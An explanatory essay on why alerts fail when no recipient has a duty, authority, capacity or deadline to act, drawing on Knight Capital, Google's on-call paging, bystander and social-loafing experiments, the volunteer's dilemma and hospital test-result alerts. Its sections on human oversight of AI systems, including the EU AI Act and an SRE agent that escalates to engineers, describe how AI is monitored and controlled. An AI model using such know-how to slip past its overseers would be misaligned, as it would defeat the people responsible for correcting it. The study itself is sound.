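# Alerts without a duty to act: escalation and the diffusion of responsibility in AI oversight

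## What an alert without a duty to act looks like

An alert is a message that warns a person of a possible problem so that they can act on it. Hospitals, airlines, stockbrokers, schools and AI companies all run alert systems, and the people who oversee AI systems depend on them too. The response to an alert depends on the recipient's position. Some recipients must respond within minutes and answer to an employer or a court if they do not. Many others can choose whether to respond, so a warning can reach the right people in time and still not prevent the problem.

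The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after warnings of this kind went unread. The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The trouble began in late July, when Knight's technicians were installing new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges and one of them missed a server. Knight had no written rule that a second technician check the work, and nobody did. The eighth server therefore kept an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already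 obtained. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's request.

At about 8:01 a.m. Eastern Time, as the servers handled pre-market orders, an internal Knight system began sending automatic e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. In about 45 minutes of trading, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of its own, producing some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

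A notification chain consists of the six steps between a problem and its remedy. Software or a person detects the problem, a message about it reaches someone (delivery), and the recipient opens the message or otherwise registers having received it (acknowledgement). The recipient then decides what the message calls for and takes that action, and finally somebody checks that the action worked. Records of the early steps can look reassuring even if the later ones never happen. If they show only that somebody sent or read a warning, and no action followed, they are a paper trail.

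Knight's chain broke at acknowledgement. Its software had detected a symptom of the fault and e-mailed staff almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Reading the e-mails might not have been enough, because they referred to Power Peg, a function that had been out of use for nine years. A reader would have had to know what Power Peg was and wonder why it appeared in an error message. The SEC called the e-mails a potential opportunity to fix the code before the opening, and found that a procedure for feeding them into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the day's events.

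Another warning got further because senior staff noticed it. When the market opened, they saw a large volume of positions building up in an account that Knight used for, among other things, trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alarms and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so viewers had to know the figure already. At busy times the screen also lagged and gave inaccurate reports. The response failed when staff had to decide what to do. Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the orders kept flowing. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

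### Duty, authority, capacity and deadline

Saying that Knight's staff ignored the e-mails assumes they were supposed to read them. Whether a recipient has failed depends on four things, and a person can have any of them without the others.

A duty to act is a requirement, set by law, contract or job role, that the recipient of an alert respond in a stated way. Regulators and courts enforce legal duties. Employers enforce job duties, usually by writing them into a contract, manual or rota and questioning anyone who neglects them. A recipient with neither kind of duty has discretion, which means they may act on the alert or ignore it without penalty. Discretion is different from professional judgement. A doctor called to a collapsing patient uses judgement in choosing a treatment but is not free to stay away.

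Knight had a legal duty, but the people who received the e-mails had complete discretion. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required brokers with direct access to the exchanges to keep controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of that access. Knight broke the rule and paid $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under it. But the rule bound the firm, and Knight had no procedure that turned that duty into a task for anyone on the e-mail list, so each of them was free to leave the messages unread. They probably did not think of themselves as exercising discretion.

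Authority to act is the power to stop, change or refer the thing the alert is about. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions under which a person supervising an AI system can reduce risk, and the first is "causal power". An observer who can only watch the harm happen lacks it, and so does a person with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Knight's technology staff had at least some authority, because they changed the code on live servers during the crisis, but they had no rule for when to take the stronger step of disconnecting.

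Capacity covers the time, knowledge, tools and attention needed to respond. Two more of the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues fall under it. One is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. The other is self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so dull that any normal person's attention would wander.

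The last condition is that the person has fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. Duty is not a separate condition, which may be fine for a theory of what makes one overseer effective. But an organisation designing an alert system cannot count on every recipient caring enough on every shift, so it can give recipients a duty to act instead of relying on their intentions.

A deadline is the time by which the recipient must respond. Without one, the recipient can accept a duty and still postpone it indefinitely. The faster the damage grows, the shorter the deadline needs to be. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so a duty to review the error e-mails by the end of the day would have been useless.

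### How on-call paging works

Software companies that run services around the clock have built alert systems with all four. The best-known description is in a Google book, first published in 2016, on site reliability engineering, the company's term for the work of keeping large services running. Google is describing its own methods, and the engineers who wrote the book admit that some of it is aspirational, but it is unusually specific about who must do what.

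The process starts with deciding which problems should reach a person. Google's *Introduction* to the book allows three kinds of monitoring output. An alert means a person must act immediately, and a ticket means a person must act within days. Everything else goes into a log, which nobody needs to read unless something else prompts them to. By that standard, Knight's 97 e-mails were log entries sent to inboxes. Google calls any system "fundamentally flawed" if it needs a person to read an e-mail and decide whether to act. According to a footnote in Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, its engineers call e-mail alerts "alert spam" because people rarely read or act on them.

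An urgent alert goes out as a page, now usually a message to a phone. It goes to one named person, the primary on-call engineer for that shift. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* recommends paging only one person because this interrupts as few people as possible and avoids the bystander effect, the tendency of people in a group to leave action to one another. A secondary engineer is usually the backup, and on some teams their only task is to contact the primary when a page goes unanswered.

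Google's *Tracking Outages* describes a central system called Escalator that records whether a human has acknowledged each page. If nobody has done so after a set interval, the system passes the page to the next person on the list. This is escalation, the passing of a warning to someone with more authority, expertise or resources, though here the next person may simply be available. *Being On-Call*, a guide from PagerDuty, which sells paging software, recommends an interval of five minutes, on the grounds that a person who can't acknowledge a page in that time probably can't deal with it either.

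Escalator began as a tool that received copies of e-mails sent to on-call mailing lists. So Google started from much the same arrangement as Knight, automatic e-mails to a list of staff, and added a record of who had responded and a rule for what to do when nobody had. A team can even keep using e-mail if something else creates the duty to act. Google's *On-Call* describes how the note-taking company Evernote e-mails its less urgent warnings to the whole team but attaches a ticket to each, to be handled the next business day.

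Acknowledging a page commits the engineer to work on it. Google's *Being On-Call* expects the engineer to assess the problem and work towards a solution, calling in colleagues or escalating as needed. The engineer must be ready to work on the live system within a time agreed with the service's owners, typically five minutes for a service that customers use directly and thirty for something less pressing. These times depend on how much failure the owners will tolerate. A service that has to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so an outage would exceed that limit if the engineer took 15 minutes to start work.

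A duty like this is restrictive and expensive. An engineer with a five-minute deadline cannot travel and has to keep a charged laptop within arm's reach. Google compensates out-of-hours duty with cash or time off. It also wants two people on call at any time and no engineer on call for more than a quarter of their working time, so covering one service from a single site takes at least eight engineers. These burdens may partly explain why so many organisations only send an e-mail to a group.

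Google also limits its engineers to two incidents per twelve-hour shift, because they found that an incident takes about six hours on average, including diagnosis, repair and follow-up. Google had already seen the team responsible for Bigtable, one of its large data-storage systems, receive so many pages and e-mail alerts that it spent much of its time looking for the few that required action and often missed problems affecting users. Some pages got a routine response and some got none. This is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts that need no action become less attentive to them. The Bigtable engineers still had the duty and authority to act, but they could not keep up with the alerts. The team recovered by switching off the e-mail alerts and temporarily lowering the performance target used to trigger pages, which gave it time to repair the underlying faults.

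After a significant incident, the team writes a postmortem, a record of what happened, why, and what the team will do to prevent a repeat. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends deciding in advance which events require one. Common triggers include any loss of data, a resolution that took too long, and a monitoring failure. The postmortem describes causes without accusing individuals, on the theory that people who expect punishment will hide problems. Senior engineers then review the draft and its list of repairs, because an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed".

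This design is weakest after an engineer acknowledges the alert. Acknowledging it stops the timer, even if the engineer then goes back to sleep. The remaining steps are no longer enforced by the software and depend on the engineer's duty to do the job, backed by the handover to the next shift and the prospect of a postmortem if the problem drags on. Closed-loop follow-up would track the alert until someone confirms that the needed action was taken, and escalate again if nobody does.

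Google has recently automated some of that. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) rewrote *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* partly to cover the effects of AI. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an AI agent that now responds to alerts before any engineer does. The agent investigates and chooses a remedy, which it carries out on its own in minor incidents, but it needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. It then waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it does not. If it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its permitted limits, it hands the incident to a human with a record of its work. The engineer is still on call, but part of the job is now overseeing an AI system.

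### Human oversight of AI

Laws and company policies have called for human oversight of AI for years without much agreement on what the phrase means. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

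The word "deliberate" matters because Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that organisations must assign particular people to it, train them and give them a place in the structure. A mailing list does not meet these requirements. Gaube and colleagues accept that several people may share the work, and think that for some systems they should, but each person needs an explicit task. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, one radiologist checks the result for the patient at hand, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy.

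Intervention can mean correcting an output, halting a process or escalating a decision. It requires enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to take it. Gaube and colleagues warn most sharply against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Such a person has a duty without authority, the reverse of the situation Knight's technology staff were in. The organisation can then point to a human in charge even though nobody has the power to intervene.

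The European Union's AI Act requires part of this. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the provider must build in the technical means for it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign that oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

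Article 26 names authority explicitly, and the competence, training and support it lists make up much of capacity. But the duty falls on the organisation, as it did at Knight. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 26 also requires an organisation to suspend a system whose use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and to inform the provider and the authorities. That is a legal duty to act, but someone inside the organisation still has to notice the danger and have the job of responding to it. The privacy professionals' association IAPP has found that companies asked about oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

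## Why more recipients can mean less action

Sending an alert to several people can guard against any one of them being asleep, busy or on holiday, but each may feel less obliged to act when others could too. Psychologists call this tendency diffusion of responsibility, and Google pages one engineer at a time partly because of it. Experiments have repeatedly found the tendency in individuals. It is less clear whether it makes a whole group less likely to act, because a larger group also contains more people who might.

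### The seizure experiment

Much of this research goes back to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the attack without calling the police, an account that later researchers have questioned. Commentators at the time blamed moral decay and the alienation of city life. Darley and Latané offered a different explanation in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each witness could see from the lit windows that others were watching, but not what they were doing. The witnesses therefore shared the responsibility for helping and any blame for not helping, and each could assume that somebody else had already called.

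To test the idea, Darley and Latané recruited 72 students at New York University, supposedly to discuss personal problems at college. Each student sat alone in a room and spoke to the others over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. The experimenter claimed not to be listening. All the other voices were recordings, including that of a young man who mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, and choked. His voice cut out about two minutes into that turn. A student who wanted to help had to leave the room and tell an assistant down the hall, and could not find out whether anyone else had done so.

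The main variable was how many other people the student believed were listening. The first three columns of the table give the results for women, who made up most of the sample.

| Bystanders, including the student | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Calculated chance that at least one of the group reports in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
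| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Every student who believed they were the only bystander eventually reported the seizure. Of those who believed they were one of five bystanders, 62% did. No student who hadn't reported it within three minutes did so later. The groups were small, with 13 students each in the first and last rows and 26 in the middle one, but the differences were large.

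Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the young man was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help when the experiment ended. Students who knew that others were listening said this had made no difference to them, so an organisation probably cannot find out whether its staff feel less responsible by asking them. A questionnaire on accepting social responsibility also did not predict who would report quickly.

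The last column of the table comes from a formula in one of the paper's footnotes. If each of n bystanders independently helps with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With five bystanders who each help 31% of the time, that chance is 84%, almost the same as the 85% chance that a lone bystander helps. A group can therefore be as likely as a lone bystander to provide help, or more likely, even if each member is less likely to help.

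The group was slower to help. By 45 seconds into the seizure, about half of the lone bystanders had gone for help, whereas Darley and Latané calculated that a group of five would have produced no help by then. If an alert has a short deadline, this delay could be as harmful as no response.

### Visible danger and real streets

Later work confirmed the effect on individuals but found that it depends heavily on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from experiments with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the situation looked dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when the bystanders knew one another.

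In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was slight, 50% of participants sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant. When he was large and threatening, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which alarms them enough to act. Many alerts lack that clarity, and an e-mail headed "Power Peg disabled" probably alarmed nobody at Knight Capital.

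Experiments also tend to involve one or two bystanders, while victims in real life may have many more. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and the English city of Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim. Each extra bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most individuals did nothing even though help nearly always came.

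Philpot and colleagues' findings undercut the popular belief that a crowd will not help a victim. They do not contradict the bystander effect, because the study did not test whether the same people would have been more willing to help if they had been alone. The researchers defined help broadly enough to include calming gestures, but their footage was silent, so they would have missed any spoken appeals. Unlike people in a street, the recipients of an e-mail usually cannot see whether someone has already stepped in. But Philpot and colleagues also cite a 2008 reanalysis of older experiments in which Stalder found that victims were more likely to get help from larger groups, even when the bystanders were in separate places and merely knew of one another.

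### E-mails to one person or many

In 2002 Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam published an experiment that came closer to an alert. They posed as a student and e-mailed 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university, to ask whether it had a biology faculty. Each message went either to one person or to that person and four others. Half of the people in the groups replied, according to The Tribune's *Log in* (2002). Among people addressed alone, 64% replied, and they were twice as likely to be very helpful, according to Hashout (2007), a blog.

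Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, tested larger groups. They sent 400 graduate students at an American university a message from a supposed fellow student who could not find the library's website. Each recipient could see from the address list and the wording how many people had received it. Of those who believed they were the only recipient, 38% replied, compared with 33% of those who saw two addressees and 14% of those who saw either 15 or 50. Adding one other addressee made little difference, and going from 15 to 50 made none, perhaps because most e-mail programs show only the first few names.

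The sender still does better with the longer list, even though each recipient is less likely to reply. If 15 people each reply independently with a probability of 14%, the chance of at least one reply is about 90%, compared with 38% for a single addressee.

The low response rate among single addressees matters just as much for alerts. Almost two-thirds of the people who seemed to be the only recipient ignored a request that would have taken a minute, and none of them had a duty to answer a stranger. Addressing a message to one person removes the excuse that somebody else will deal with it, but it does not oblige that person to respond.

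The type of request also matters. Blair and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Lewis and others that used the same group sizes but asked people to fill in a survey. Response rates did not differ between group sizes. A survey needs many answers, so even a person addressed alone would assume that others had received it. In another study, Markey asked for help in 400 chat rooms. Help took longer to arrive when more people were present, but this pattern nearly disappeared when the request named someone. Markey did not assign the rooms at random, so the busier ones may have differed in other ways.

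### Two people checking one machine

Unlike answering a stranger's e-mail, watching an automated system is often someone's job, and safety-critical industries commonly give that job to two people. The usual argument is that a second person adds redundancy, as a backup part does. If one inspector catches 70% of faults, a second who works independently raises the total to 91% and a third to 97.3%. The calculation fails if each inspector makes less effort because the others are there, which psychologists call social loafing.

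In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. Among other tasks, participants could check an automated system's 144 diagnoses against the raw readings. Half were solely responsible for these checks. The other half believed that a partner at the next computer, behind a partition, was doing the same checks and that only the team's result would count.

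People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people in pairs checked 85 each. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. Pairs were clearly ahead at first, but over the 48 minutes people working alone increased their checking while people in pairs slightly reduced theirs. The automation never failed in this experiment, so it measured effort but not missed faults.

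In the experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people in pairs who expected only a team result each found, on average, 25% fewer faults than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. People in pairs who expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as people working alone, and together they found more faults than one person did. Both groups worked with a partner, so the loafing seems to have come from the belief that nobody would trace the work back to an individual.

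Having two people check in turn also seems to work better. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) had people search images for rare targets, as radiologists do when they screen for breast cancer. The second inspector spent less time searching when the first inspector's marks were visible, but neither inspector reduced their effort when the marks were hidden from the second. Two inspectors found more targets than one in both arrangements.

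People may also check less carefully when the other checker is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of the students received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot seemed almost perfect until it missed five defects in the last quarter of the task. Students working after it found 3.3 of the five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at nearly the whole surface of the boards and reported high effort, so the students with the robot apparently looked at the same things with less attention. They may have felt that the robot shared their responsibility, or they may have trusted it too much because it had been reliable. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, the problem would not have shown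 up in a log of what the students had viewed.

Software can also make a person feel less responsible by leaving them little to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the participant, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out any others as unsafe. The correct action stayed available in the first nine situations, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

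Afterwards, participants who had been left with one action felt less morally responsible than the rest. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about what was going on. Participants with two options felt as responsible as those with six. Removing the choice improved results, since the one remaining action was the right one until the last round. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not rise to offset the drop in their own.

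Faas and colleagues varied the number of choices, not the number of recipients, so their study did not test diffusion of responsibility, but it suggests that authority and a sense of duty are connected. A person who can only click "approve" may not feel responsible for the outcome, even as the sole recipient of every alert. The crashes were simulated and the participants were not professional overseers, so the effect may differ in a real control room.

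### The volunteer's dilemma

People who are neither confused nor lazy might also hold back because each would prefer that someone else act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Wikipedia's *Volunteer's dilemma* gives the example of a power cut in a neighbourhood. The electricity company will fix the fault if one resident calls, but every resident would prefer that somebody else did.

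Suppose that n people receive an alert. Any of them can act, but whoever acts loses c. If at least one acts, every recipient gains b, which is larger than c. They decide at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. A recipient who acts is certain to end up with b − c, while one who waits gets b if somebody else acts and nothing otherwise.

Let q be the probability that any one recipient does nothing. The other n − 1 recipients all do nothing with probability q^(n−1), so waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If waiting were worth more than acting, everyone would wait, and then it would pay to act. If acting were worth more, everyone would act, and then it would pay to wait. When all the recipients behave alike, the only stable arrangement is one in which acting and waiting are worth the same:

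b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

q^(n−1) = c/b

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium. "Mixed" means that each person acts with some probability instead of always or never. The probability that nobody acts is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). A single recipient always acts, because nobody else can and b is larger than c.

The next table uses a cost equal to a tenth of the benefit. In the last column, for comparison, each recipient acts independently with a probability of 0.7, however many others there are.

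| Recipients | Each one acts (dilemma) | Nobody acts (dilemma) | Nobody acts (fixed probability of 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 0.24% |
| 12 | 19% | 8.1% | 0.00005% |

Adding people makes total inaction more likely in the dilemma, but far less likely when each person's probability of acting is fixed. In the dilemma, a recipient is willing to act only if there is a large enough risk that everyone else will fail to. In equilibrium, the risk that everyone else fails to act always equals c/b (the second line of the derivation), here 10%, whether there is one other recipient or eleven. As the group grows, each person becomes more likely to do nothing, so the chance that nobody acts rises towards 10% but never exceeds it. If c/b were 50%, the chance of total inaction would be 25% with two recipients and 42% with five.

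The model makes the strong assumptions that all recipients lose the same amount by acting and gain the same amount if anyone acts, know how many of them there are, and have read and understood the alert. It also assumes that one person's action brings the full benefit and that recipients cannot confer, so it does not cover cases such as the debate among OpenAI employees over whether to tell the police about a user.

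The standard version also assumes that people care only about their own payoffs. *Let George Do It* drops this assumption and reports an experiment, with groups of two to eight, that tried to find out what attitudes people already had towards helping others. Concern for the victim does not remove the dilemma, because a person who wants the victim to get help can still hope that somebody else will provide it. But that concern makes b larger, which lowers the ceiling on the chance that nobody helps. A person who wants to be the one who helps also has a smaller c.

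The experiments do not fit the model's main prediction very well. In the seizure study, the calculated chance that nobody had helped by the end was about the same for one, two and five bystanders. In the e-mail study, it fell as the number of recipients grew. In the model, a lone recipient always acts, but most lone recipients in the library experiment did nothing. A fixed probability of 0.7 is no more realistic, because people do respond to the presence of others. The political scientist Scott Sagan worked out an intermediate case, summarised by Cymek and colleagues in their chemical-plant paper. If loafing lowers individual reliability by about 15% with each person added, a crew of two or three is more reliable than one person, but larger crews become less reliable and eventually do worse than a single operator.

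The weaker assumption behind the calculation that favours long lists is that recipients respond independently. They often ignore an alert for the same reason as each other. If there is a 10% chance that an alert looks like routine noise to everyone who gets it and is therefore ignored, the chance that nobody acts is at least 10%, however many people receive it. For this reason, a longer list would probably not have helped at Knight.

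### Naming one person

The volunteer's dilemma also has stable arrangements in which exactly one person acts and the rest do nothing. The one who acts cannot gain by stopping, since nobody else would step in, and the others have no reason to join. There is one such arrangement for each recipient, but a group that cannot communicate cannot tell which one to follow. Naming one person to act solves this problem if everyone knows who it is.

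This works only if the named person gains more than they lose by acting. An employee who halts a trading system or questions a senior colleague may lose a lot, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A duty to act changes this by adding a penalty for doing nothing. If the penalty is p, a sole recipient acts whenever c is less than b + p, even if c is larger than b. The expectation of individual feedback, which restored the pairs' performance in the monitoring experiment, may have worked as such a penalty, though a mild one.

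Naming one person also gives everyone else a good reason to stand back, which is dangerous if that person is away or lacks the authority to act. Google's method of passing an unanswered page to the next engineer reduces that risk without bringing back the dilemma. The second engineer is paged only because the first has not responded, so they know that nobody is dealing with the problem. If each engineer responds to 70% of pages and their failures are independent, adding the second cuts missed alerts from 30% to 9%, with a few minutes' delay when the first doesn't respond. A hospital that sends one scan result to two doctors at once, without saying which must follow it up, avoids the delay but lets each assume that the other is handling it.

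## Hospital scan results sent to two doctors

The veterans' hospital in Houston, Texas, routinely sent worrying scan results to two clinicians in case one of them missed something. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) expected the hospital's electronic records to eliminate missed results, but found that some patients got no timely follow-up even after a clinician had read the alert. This happened more often when two clinicians received the alert. Unlike the students in the e-mail experiments, the recipients were professionals whose job was to look after these patients.

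### From scan to alert

A radiologist who saw an abnormality that needed action marked the scan with a standard code, which alerted the person who had ordered the scan, usually a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The alert appeared in a window that opened whenever that person logged in or moved between patients' records. Clinicians could not switch off these alerts, but they could bypass the window. An alert disappeared once the recipient opened it, or after two weeks unopened. Radiologists had to speak to a clinician directly only if the finding was life-threatening or needed emergency treatment.

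If somebody else, such as a trainee, a specialist or a colleague standing in, had ordered the scan, the patient's regular primary care clinician was also alerted. About half of the alerts (607 of 1,196) had two recipients. The hospital expected clinicians to process alerts promptly, but the software did not specify which recipient had to act. Singh and colleagues treated both as responsible.

The study covered 123,638 outpatient scans at the hospital and its five satellite clinics between November 2007 and June 2008. Two weeks after each alert, the researchers checked whether any recipient had opened it. At four weeks, a reviewer who did not know whether the alert had been opened searched the patient's record for a response, such as a call to the patient, a referral or another test. If the reviewer found none, a second researcher checked the record and usually telephoned the clinician in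 case they had acted without recording it. An alert with two recipients counted as followed up if either of them acted.

Nobody opened 217 of the alerts (18.1%), and 92 (7.7%) had no timely follow-up. About two-thirds of those 92 scans had raised suspicion of cancer. The researchers urged the clinicians to act, and half of the 92 patients received appropriate follow-up within a week. Nine months after the scans, 11 of the 92 had a new cancer diagnosis.

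| Alerts | Number | Never opened | No timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 979 | n/a | 7.3% |
| Not opened | 217 | n/a | 9.7% |
| One recipient | 589 | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| Two recipients | 607 | 24.0% | 8.7% |
| Alert only | 745 | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| Alert and a conversation with the radiologist | 206 | 17.0% | 1.5% |

The last two rows leave out patients who entered hospital soon after the alert, since doctors there might have dealt with the finding anyway.

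### Reading an alert made little difference

Clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of the alerts that somebody had opened and 9.7% of those that nobody had. If opening an alert had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one study in five (p = 0.2). Somebody had opened the alert for 71 of the 92 missed results.

Patients could also get care without anyone opening the alert, because clinicians could read the radiologist's report in the patient's record. Trainees left almost half of their alerts unopened, probably because they worked in the clinic for only half a day to a day every two weeks. In 74 of those cases, the record still showed a response, 34 by the trainee and 40 by another clinician. Anyone who used a log of opened alerts to measure follow-up would have missed these responses and counted the 71 opened but neglected results as successes.

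Singh and Thomas (2010) found a similar pattern in a companion study of 1,163 alerts about blood tests, *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record*. There was no timely follow-up for 6.4% of opened alerts and 10.1% of unopened ones, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.13). Unopened alerts lacked timely follow-up slightly more often in both studies, so opening an alert probably helps a little. But about four-fifths of the missed results in the two studies combined came from alerts that somebody had opened.

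### What a second recipient did to the odds

The odds of a miss are the number of missed results divided by the number followed up. With one recipient, clinicians missed 39 results and followed up 550, for odds of 0.071. With two, they missed 53 and followed up 554, for odds of 0.096. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 1.35. A ratio of 1 would mean the number of recipients made no difference. The raw difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

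Singh and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They controlled for the type of scan, the job and specialty of the person who ordered it, whether the radiologist had spoken to a clinician, and whether the patient had been admitted to hospital. The odds ratio for two recipients rose to 1.99, meaning that results sent to two people had roughly double the odds of no follow-up. If lone recipients miss 6.6% of results, doubling the odds raises that to about 12%.

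The 95% confidence interval for this ratio ran from 1.06 to 3.48, so the Houston figures fit anything from a 6% increase in the odds to more than a tripling. The doubling is a rough estimate, because the interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference in the odds, and the regression estimated a dozen effects from 92 missed results.

### Did each clinician leave it to the other?

Singh and colleagues suggest that the primary care clinician and the person who ordered the scan may each have assumed that the other was following it up. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible. That is a small share of the 111 cases they called about, but the researchers were not collecting explanations, so others may have thought the same without saying so.

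The two groups of alerts also differed in ways unrelated to diffusion of responsibility. The study did not randomly assign which results went to two people. A second alert went out because a trainee, specialist or substitute had ordered the scan, and these people may have been less available or not expected to see the patient again. The primary care clinician received results from a scan they had not ordered. The regression could adjust for job and specialty, but not for how well either clinician knew the patient.

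Trainees alone explain much of the difference in opening rates. Among alerts with two recipients, 24% went unopened, compared with 12% of those with one, even though a click by either recipient counted. The hospital's rules called for a second alert whenever a trainee ordered the scan. If that always happened, removing the trainees' alerts leaves 415 with two recipients, of which 12.5% went unopened, almost the same as for lone recipients. The share without follow-up falls from 8.7% to 8.2%, compared with 6.6% for lone recipients. The odds were still doubled in the regression, which treated trainees as a separate category, so the effect may be real, but its size depends heavily on the adjustments.

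The subject of an alert may matter more than how many people receive it. Singh and Thomas found that the odds of no follow-up were about seven times as high when a blood test pointed to a new diagnosis as when the patient's condition was already known. Patients with a known condition were probably already receiving care for it.

The effect of telephone calls is also hard to isolate. Clinicians missed only 3 of the 206 results that a radiologist had also discussed with one of them. After adjustment, the odds of a miss were 88% lower than with an alert alone. A conversation makes clear who has received the news and lets that person say the patient is not theirs. But radiologists mostly called about emergencies, which clinicians would have treated quickly anyway.

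In one case at the same hospital, adding a recipient clearly helped. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) investigated follow-up of a test for hidden blood in stool, which can be a sign of bowel cancer, in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*. Many patients returned their sample cards without a doctor's order in the computer, so laboratory staff listed a laboratory colleague as having ordered the test. The software should have copied the alert to the patient's primary care clinician, but an incorrect setting prevented this, and the laboratory employee did not know they were the only recipient.

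Of these positive results, 29.9% had no timely follow-up, compared with 4.5% of those that reached clinicians in the normal way. In November 2008, the hospital corrected the setting so that the primary care clinician also received the alert. The share without timely follow-up fell immediately to 5.4% and stayed low for the four months of tracking. Before the correction, the only recipient had no role in treating the patient, so naming one recipient had not been enough.

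### Absent doctors and full inboxes

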